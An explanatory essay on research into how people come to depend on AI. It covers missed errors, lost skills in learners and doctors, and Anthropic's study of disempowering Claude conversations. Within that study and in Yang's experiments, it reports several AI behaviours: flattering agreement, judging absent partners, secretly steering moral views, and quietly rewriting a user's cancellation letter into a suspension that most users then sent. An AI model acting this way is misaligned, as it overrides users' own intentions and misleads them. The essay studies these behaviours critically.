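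People also become worse at spotting errors when there are few to find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare, such as abnormal blood cells, tend to answer "no" too often and miss more of the real cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that highly accurate output can be harder to verify than less accurate output. It adds that the number of errors depends on how much people use the system. If a model's error rate falls to a fifth of what it was but someone asks it ten times as many questions, they will receive twice as many wrong answers.

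Programmers already face this problem with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 tasks the fault was hidden and the code passed the automatic checks, though the researchers had warned that these checks did not cover everything. Participants failed to fix 43 of these faults, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

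A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one in 11. A single success may therefore be enough to restore trust, though the sample is very small. Participants did better in the second half of the study, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, which fits the evidence that feedback helps.

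Whether someone relies on an AI sensibly depends less on how often she accepts its answers than on whether she checks those where a mistake would do serious harm, and whether she grows more cautious on subjects where the AI is weak. Someone who accepts 99% of answers may be using a very good system well. Her own confidence is a poor guide to how well she is judging the answers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that a clearer display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. She would learn more by occasionally checking an answer against another source, which provides some of the feedback that everyday use lacks.

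Checking also takes knowledge. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A beginner who lets the agent write all her code may never learn enough to check it.

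## Losing skill and persistence when AI does the work

People who let AI do their work may be unable to do it themselves when the AI is unavailable. Researchers take the AI away and test people to find out how much skill they have lost or failed to learn.

People can do badly on such a test for several reasons. A woman who once spoke good French may have grown rusty after years of letting her phone translate. A pupil who copied every homework answer from a chatbot may never have learned the skill. Someone else may be able to do the work but give up sooner because doing it alone now seems slow. The woman probably needs a few weeks of speaking French, while the pupil has to start from the beginning and the person who gives up needs a reason to keep trying.

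### Why effort builds skill

People tend to remember things longer, and apply them better, when learning them took some work. Psychologists call obstacles that help people learn in this way desirable difficulties. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, explain that students often mistake the effort for a sign that they are learning badly, and so prefer easier methods that teach them less. A pupil who reads a chatbot's solution to a fraction problem may find every step obvious and conclude that she could have done it herself. But she hasn't practised choosing the steps, which she will have to do in an exam.

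The amount of help someone takes is a poor measure of how much practice they lose. Suppose a chess student meets 20 positions in an evening, of which eight are easy for her, eight are solvable with effort and four are too hard to teach her anything. She loses very little practice if she gets help only with the 12 that are easy or too hard, but nearly all of it if she gets help only with the eight she could have solved with effort.

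### Ten minutes with AI, then none

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether even a short session with AI affects how people work afterwards without it. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In the first, some participants could use a GPT-5 assistant while working on 12 fraction problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The other participants did all 15 problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

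| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved, after AI and without it | Test problems skipped, after AI and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% and 73% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the gap. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But someone with the assistant could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This rule and a simple attention check removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had AI. The comparison group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while similar people stayed in the AI group.

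For the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had AI, and excluded about 12% of each group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and took it away before the test, so both groups lost a form of help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to six, which means the average person in the AI group solved about 0.2 fewer of the three test problems. The difference in how often people skipped problems could easily have been due to chance.

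The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People did skip more questions after using AI, though the researchers also counted any answer made in under five seconds as a skip. The experiments therefore give fair evidence that people do slightly worse right after AI help, and weaker evidence that they give up sooner.

In the second experiment, people who asked the assistant for hints did better on the test than people who asked for answers, but participants chose how to use it, so the hints may not explain the difference. Of those who had the assistant, 61% said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. The 37 people who ignored the assistant also worked alone but solved 89%,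 so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

Critics doubt that the experiments' results apply well to ordinary life. Participants earned a flat fee of about $3 and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, writes that she wouldn't have been motivated either if someone had encouraged her to use AI and then suddenly taken it away. *Skinner's AI*, by flyingpenguin, objects that the experiments show how quickly people come to depend on a tool under engineered conditions, with the answers loaded in advance.

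The comparison group received the same pay, so low pay alone can't explain the gap. But the critics are right that the gap could reflect a passing reaction, since nobody tested the participants again the next day. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. They haven't tested either idea. Missed practice may explain much of the gap in fractions, because people who took the answers had worked through far fewer problems before the test.

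### Chess players with a button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much longer experiment on people who wanted to learn. They gave 216 chess club members a training app for 12 weeks. When a practice game reached a position with one best move, the app sometimes alerted the player without naming the move, then gave feedback on the move the player made. Some players, chosen at random, could also press a button whenever they liked to see the best move. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the button was the only difference between the groups.

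Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap persisted in tests weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so annoyance at losing the button can't explain it. Players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. Using it on positions they could have solved with effort hurt their learning, while help with trivial or impossibly hard positions made little difference.

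Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, the missing games would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. Fewer games would then explain less than half of the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game.

The players knew what was happening. One said that using the button wouldn't win games against humans later on. When the researchers asked those who had the button what training they would like in future, the most popular choice, at 40%, was no tips at all. Players could always leave the button alone, but resisting it takes effort. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI use by junior researchers to show that a tempting tool can leave people worse off even if they never use it. The model also allows for cases in which AI leads people to acquire more skill.

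More motivated players lost less from having the button, but stronger players didn't lose less than weaker ones. Glessmer points out that both groups still improved more than club members who hadn't joined the study. This comparison shows that people can learn a good deal from a badly designed tool, but not that the tips themselves helped, because the other club members had missed 12 weeks of extra practice.

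### Homework and exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints that teachers had designed. Practice grades rose by 48% with the ordinary version and by 127% with the hints. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it.

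The hints prevented most of that harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this as a gain, because the students with hints did not demonstrably learn more than students without AI. Their practice grades had still more than doubled, so good homework marks may be weak evidence of learning.

A study of Chinese secondary schools found a similar split over a longer period. David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land. Six months after pupils began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, The Decoder reports. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 to 24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

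These pupils weren't assigned to use AI, and they reported when they had started. The researchers compared each pupil's progress with that of pupils who hadn't started yet. This removes fixed differences between pupils, but it can't rule out that some turned to AI because they had begun to fall behind. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) use ten years of records from an online learning platform and also conclude that generative AI has cut both the time students spend on mathematics problems and what they learn from them.

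### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 people who were already programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test than those who had not, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference could have been chance.

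Four people had the AI write all the code, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz afterward. Seven others asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, roughly the average for people who had no AI. Two people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about what it had written averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and better programmers may simply ask better questions. Anthropic itself says the patterns don't show cause and effect, and that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict long-term skill.

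The researchers had trouble keeping a comparison group. In early trials on another recruitment site, between a quarter and a third of the people they told not to use AI used it anyway.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the experiment proves AI makes people slower and dumber, and likens its design to that of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. That widely shared MIT study, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with or without AI, and warned of a build-up of "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues say small samples limit both studies. Less brain activity is also expected when a machine does part of a task, and doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost an ability.

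### Doctors who already had the skill

Students and programmers who rely on AI may fail to learn. There is much less evidence that experts lose skills they already have, and the best-known example comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

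The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients they examined without the software in the later period. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop.

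A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the AI software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before that period and 30.0% after it. Six of the 13 found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often and two about as often, which is roughly what chance would produce.

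Both trials' results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to on-screen markers may search less carefully when the markers are missing, then search carefully again once the software is permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they had the software. The trials also differed slightly in which growths they counted. Some of the less experienced Norwegians did so few examinations in the last period that their trial could have missed a modest change.

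Beginners may even benefit. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the software, 39.5% against 31.9%, though they didn't clearly keep the gain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with such software did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

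### Trials in which AI helped people learn

The best evidence that ordinary chatbots can help people learn comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did, nearly always ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the group without it. A week later, the group that had been given access was still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.068). It also wrote better essays that day on a new task without AI.

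Students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating explains about a fifth of the gain on that test. They saw no cheating a week later.

The trial conflicts less with the findings on homework than it may seem to, because the students used the time AI saved them differently. Both groups of undergraduates studied for about the same amount of time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. The Chinese pupils used AI to finish their homework sooner. A student who saves 20 minutes on an essay may learn more if she spends them reading, but will probably learn less if she spends them on her phone.

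The undergraduates also used AI mostly to explain things. Among those who used it, 61% used it as a tutor, 9% had it write for them, and 27% did both. The students who only had it write for them got high marks for their first essays, but that advantage was gone a week later. There were very few of these students, though, and again, students chose how to use the tool. The type of test probably mattered as well. A good explanation of gene editing includes many of the answers to a multiple-choice test on the subject, but people don't learn to solve fractions or play chess just by reading explanations.

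AI tutors designed for teaching have also done well. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested one with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils who had its help then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The human tutors who worked with the system praised the questions it drafted to make pupils think. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a trial in which undergraduate physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from classes that used active learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, mathematics hints written by an older version of ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% with no help.

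Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average learning gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. This is good evidence against the claim that AI generally makes people learn less. But many of these studies tested tools with built-in limits, and some compared AI with another kind of lesson, so the average is a poor guide to how much a teenager learns when using an ordinary chatbot at home.

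Finished work doesn't show whether someone used AI to replace practice or to add to it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers who differ in this way can produce the same program. Yao followed 10,419 users of a practice site for competitive programming and checked who went on to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds for these contests selected people who had used AI to add to their practice and screened out those who had used it as a replacement.

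### Which skills are worth keeping

People have always dropped skills when a tool took over the work. Few sailors can now fix their position by the stars, because satellite navigation is faster and more accurate, and most sailors are no worse off without the skill. A test taken without AI may also measure the wrong thing, because the programmers who did badly on the quiz will have an AI assistant at work, just as an accountant will have a spreadsheet.

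This objection is right about many skills. Losing a skill seems to matter only if the person needs it to check the tool's work, to manage when the tool is unavailable, or to live as she wants.

Checking a tool's work often takes less skill than doing the work. A rough sense of numbers is enough to spot an absurd restaurant bill. But programmers must know how to find faults to catch an agent's mistakes, and the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did worst at this. If tools become reliable enough, or if other software can check them, people will need less of this skill. Until then, people who lose it will be more likely to accept wrong answers.

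Whether someone must cope without a tool depends on their situation. A weekend sailor whose satellite receiver fails can usually see the harbour, while a crew in mid-ocean may need to navigate by the stars. A doctor may move to a hospital that doesn't have the software. How quickly the skill comes back also matters. If the Norwegian results hold up, doctors who stop using the software will soon regain their skill, and the loss will be much less serious than it appears from the Polish figures.

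The chess players wanted to get better at chess, and the button roughly halved their improvement. That was a loss even though they had no practical need to play well, since computers have beaten the best humans for decades and nobody's job or safety depended on the result. Someone who wants to write her own wedding speech, or speak to her grandmother in Polish, loses something in the same way when a machine does it for her, even if it does it well. Someone who never cared about writing speeches only saves time by having a machine write one.

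This test is harder to apply to children. Liu and colleagues argue that pupils need fractions and reading before they can learn algebra or follow a complex argument, even though these skills may look like tasks to leave to a machine. An adult who stops doing fractions knows roughly what she is giving up, but a twelve-year-old can't yet know whether she will want to be an engineer. That is a good reason to let children drop fewer skills than adults.

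## Handing personal decisions and moral judgements to a chatbot

People ask chatbots whether to leave a husband, take a job or forgive a friend. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that about 6% of conversations with Claude asked for this kind of guidance, mostly about health, careers, relationships and money. Such advice is harder to check than the answer to a fraction problem. Whether someone should take a job far from their parents depends partly on how much they want to see them, so even well-informed advice can be wrong for the person who gets it.

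### Situational disempowerment

Situational disempowerment can affect a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead him to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. He could know about the species, but unnoticed pressure could lead him to put economic needs above protecting them, against his own values. Or he could know the facts and care about the forest, but run short of time and submit a chatbot-written comment that misstates his position. Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to approve of conversations that risk this disempowerment.

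The definition applies whichever position a person holds on the forest, so a chatbot that talked a sincere supporter of the development into opposing it would disempower him too. It also describes what happens in one situation rather than what a person is capable of, so it covers the man who submitted the chatbot's comment even though he can still write his own next time.

The part about values is the hardest to apply, because people who have revised their values after hearing a good argument may at first look much like people whose values a chatbot has displaced. By "values", Sharma and colleagues mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, so it would help to know whether the man still agreed with his new judgement months later.

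### How the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

A transcript rarely shows what the user values. Two women might each send a break-up message that Claude wrote. One would have written much the same message herself, while the other wanted to save the relationship and by the next morning regrets sending it. The researchers therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which a conversation can have even if no disempowerment follows.

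The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user meant harm. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest, from "none" to "severe". For example, asking whether to send a message now counts as mild potential for distorted action, and handing over many decisions in different parts of one's life counts as severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret. Software then grouped summaries of similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

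| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | about 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | about 0.5% | none found |
| Actions | about 0.02% (1 in 6,000) | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The researchers use the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, about one in ten showed signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs. For actions, the share was about one in 50.

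The rates differ widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which featured in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate for someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss her marriage.

### What people handed over

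In one common pattern, Claude wrote complete messages, emojis included, for users to send to people they were dating, and told the users how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the messages nearly unchanged and came back for the next one. Some users later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

Other users asked Claude to judge people who weren't part of the conversation. After hearing one side of the story, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told some users to leave them. A much smaller group addressed Claude as "Master" or asked its permission for everyday things, and one user asked whether to shower or eat first.

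Claude seldom pushed users to hand over their decisions or moral judgements. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that users asked for these answers and usually accepted them with little objection. Making the assistant less flattering would therefore solve only part of the problem, because people can also hand their decisions to a frank adviser.

The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. The most common was vulnerability, such as a crisis or a bereavement, which was severe in about one in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in one in 1,200, and severe dependence on it for daily life in one in 2,500. In one in 3,900, the user treated Claude as a supreme authority. Disempowerment potential was generally higher where these factors were stronger, as was the share of conversations in which it seemed to have led to harm.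 This doesn't show that the factors cause the harm, because someone whose marriage is collapsing, for example, has more painful decisions to ask about and would face them even without Claude.

### An increase with no clear cause

Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this result comes from conversations that users had chosen to rate. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics.

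Better models may explain the increase, even if people haven't changed how they use Claude for personal matters. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 are potentially disempowering and 300 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model prevents 200 of those complaints, the same 50 conversations make up 6.25% of the remaining 800, up from 5%. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their chats. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these causes.

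### Reasons to doubt the figures

Anthropic was studying its own product. The findings are unflattering, which makes them more credible, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. But nobody outside the company can examine the same conversations.

A Claude model also did the rating. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. Even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of rare cases. The researchers found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If the model had wrongly put one in every 2,000 conversations into that group, 750 of them would be false alarms.

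The figures for actual harm, by contrast, are probably too low. The model was given each conversation on its own, so it would miss a woman who regretted her message the next day and told a friend instead of Claude, or anyone who never realised something had gone wrong. This is probably why the study detected no value judgements that had actually been distorted.

The study also has no good way to count cases in which sound advice weakens a person's habit of deciding for themselves. A man might ask a chatbot every evening whether to accept an invitation, what to say to his boss or how to spend Saturday. Each answer suits him, so each conversation looks harmless. After two years he may find it hard to choose without asking, but the ratings for dependence would reflect this only if he mentioned it.

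*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, offers a theory of how this could happen. In their account, people gradually give up decisions without noticing, and beyond some threshold they struggle to take them back. They lose confidence in their own judgement and become less able to tolerate uncertainty. Eventually the dependence feels like a preference, so they no longer want to decide for themselves.

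This is still only a theory, and it resembles Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues reply that writing replaced only memory, while AI can replace judgement, and that companies design AI products to keep people using them. They add that a personalised assistant, unlike a book, collects more information about its user as she gets less practice at choosing. These differences are real, but they don't show that the harm occurs. The last stage would also be hard to identify, because a person who has lost the ability to choose and one who sensibly dislikes choosing restaurants would both say that they prefer to ask. Researchers could tell them apart by taking the assistant away for a few weeks and seeing how each one managed.

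### Whether people follow the advice

Most people seem to act on personal advice from chatbots. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed these topics said they had followed its advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

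However, 59.5% of a comparison group who had only talked about their hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice. Some people in both groups may have been counting things they would have done anyway. Only about 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those. The advice also had no lasting effect on happiness compared with a chat about hobbies. A single conversation therefore seems to have done little harm or good on average, although people in a crisis may respond differently.

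A chatbot can also change what people consider right and wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people judged moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements shifted as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later, whereas most of the effect in the political experiments faded. The study was small, and an ordinary assistant has no such instructions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI verdicts on moral dilemmas influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people when the AI gave reasons, but less when it didn't. This is mildly reassuring, because people can examine the reasons they are given.

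AI advice may have little effect on decisions that involve real money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, others with another participant or with nobody. People rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it endorsed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. But donations averaged £26 after AI advice, £28 after human advice and £30 without any, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

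The AI also seems to have adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. In this case, the greater danger seems to be that a chatbot will simply agree with its user rather than replace her values with its own.

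### When it is reasonable to defer

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A doctor has great power over a patient because she controls his access to medicines and shapes his understanding of his illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient isn't disempowered if she uses that power for what he considers his own good.

On matters of fact, the case for deferring can be very strong. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions about an illness correctly 90% of the time, her patient does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the doctor is right in 36% of cases (0.9 × 0.4), and only the patient is right in 6% (0.1 × 0.6). So when they disagree, the doctor is right six times out of seven, and the patient does best to accept her answer even when he feels sure of his own.

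Some philosophers conclude that an expert's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a reliable AI's verdict should instead be added to them. He would normally have people defer to such a system, but names four situations in which they should hold back or reconsider:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
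- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- An equally reliable expert or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably hasn't considered.

The patient might remember a bad childhood drug reaction that is missing from his records. The six-in-seven figure would then no longer apply to that drug, because it holds only if he has no special knowledge to add.

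By this standard, the woman who quarrelled with her sister had little reason to defer to the chatbot. It has no track record of being right about whether sisters should forgive each other, and she knows thirty years of family history that she didn't type in. She could still treat its reply as one opinion among several, since it might include something she had overlooked.

Even reliable expertise about facts doesn't settle questions of value. A surgeon may know that an operation offers the best chance of a cure but could leave the patient hoarse. A singer and an accountant facing the same odds could reasonably make different choices. The surgeon can explain the risk, but she can't know how much singing matters to them unless they tell her.

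A chatbot can still give an opinion. If a father asks whether it would be wrong to read his daughter's diary, a good friend would probably say yes and explain why. Yet the model that graded replies in Sharma and colleagues' preference-model test could count a direct answer as disempowering. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added words such as "but you know best", which do little to protect anyone's judgement. A frank answer with reasons may leave the father better able to decide than a polite refusal.

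The harm also depends partly on what other help a person has. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, but some said they used Claude because they couldn't afford a professional. An outside opinion can also restore a person's judgement. A woman whose partner has spent years telling her that everything is her fault may need to hear that it isn't.

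When choosing whom to ask for advice, people seem to want advisers who understand what they care about, even if those advisers disagree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion that would mean less time with their children. Each person chose among three AI advisers. The most popular adviser, chosen by 40%, reasoned from the values the person ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour.

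### Why users feel more in control

People who use chatbots heavily often say they have gained agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily users. The researchers, most of them at Google or a partner firm, interviewed people at home or at work and asked them to record noteworthy experiences with AI. Users said it helped them complete tasks, think clearly, manage their feelings and deal with other people. Fewer said it helped them deal with institutions, though one father felt better able to judge the clinicians treating his autistic son.

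This feeling seemed to keep people using AI even after serious mistakes. A chatbot promised one business owner a presentation for investors, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her in much bigger ways, including recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

People whose lives were unpredictable or who had little support gained the most. One woman who worked several jobs and had recently lost a parent said a chatbot had taken over the role of her best friend. She credited it with helping her leave her partner, get an abusive manager fired and reverse her prediabetes. People with steadier lives tended to use AI for narrower tasks and noticed less change.

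In the Claude study, conversations with vulnerable users had more potential for disempowerment. Both findings could be true, because someone with nobody else to ask has more to gain from good advice and is less likely to hear from anyone that the advice is bad. A blood test can show whether the woman's prediabetes has gone, though not whether the chatbot helped. It is much harder to say whether she was right to leave her partner.

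Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or short-lived. They deliberately recruited enthusiastic users and had no comparison group. Several participants feared that AI was weakening their ability to think. One kept asking ChatGPT for new drafts of her work emails because she assumed that anything it wrote was better than what she could write. Still, the interviews are good evidence against treating everyone who relies on a chatbot as a victim, since some use it to do things they had wanted to do for years.

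Familiarity may also strengthen reliance. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close they found the AI more than tailoring to their personal details did. All of them used an AI, so the study can't show how they would have felt after five days of talking to a friend.

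### When an assistant holds people to their past

A chatbot that remembers its user can save her some explaining, but it can also get in the way when she changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that put what they learned from earlier conversations ahead of the user's current instruction.

In a test by Yang, six models acted as assistant to an executive who had dismissed a senior employee. After ten rounds of discussion, the executive reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement to carry out the new decision. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four of 45, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang made the same requests without the earlier discussion, all five models tested wrote every letter. A good colleague might reasonably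 ask why someone has changed course, but 71 of the 197 texts contained changes that nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

Yang then tested what people do with an altered letter. In an exercise with an imaginary investment, 360 participants backed a start-up, decided to withdraw and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. Forty-five sent that letter, and seven sent a real cancellation. Of the 60 people in the group that received the letter they had asked for, 53 sent it. People with the altered letter didn't rate the assistant as any more likely to have questioned their decision.

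Not all of the 75% who sent the wrong letter were deceived. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they now wanted to suspend the investment, and only 11 still wanted to cancel it. Many people in the other group also came to prefer suspending it, so the original decision can't have been very firm. Participants had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter themselves. Even so, those 11 people sent a letter that didn't match the intention they reported minutes later, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues mean by a distorted action.

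An earlier instruction can also deserve priority over a later one. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project never to give him complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had set that rule himself, whereas it would be a problem if an assistant inferred a rule from his past behaviour and enforced it without asking.

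### Agents that act without asking

The people in Yang's experiment could read the letter before it went out, but an agent with access to a user's email account could send one without showing it to her first. Sharma and colleagues include actions taken on someone's behalf in their definition of disempowerment, so an agent could disempower its user without her knowing it had acted.

Many people are wary of handing decisions to a chatbot. When Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser they would use for new tasks, 12% chose none when the adviser would only give advice, compared with 38% when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, and people may become less cautious once an agent has handled a few errands well.

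How much an agent should decide alone depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose it makes 20 small choices a week for a woman, and 95% of them match what she would have chosen. It will get about one wrong each week. If it checked every choice with her and each check took half a minute, she would spend ten minutes a week to catch that one mistake. That is well worth her time if the agent was about to decline a friend's wedding invitation, but not if it was about to order the wrong brand of dishwasher tablets.

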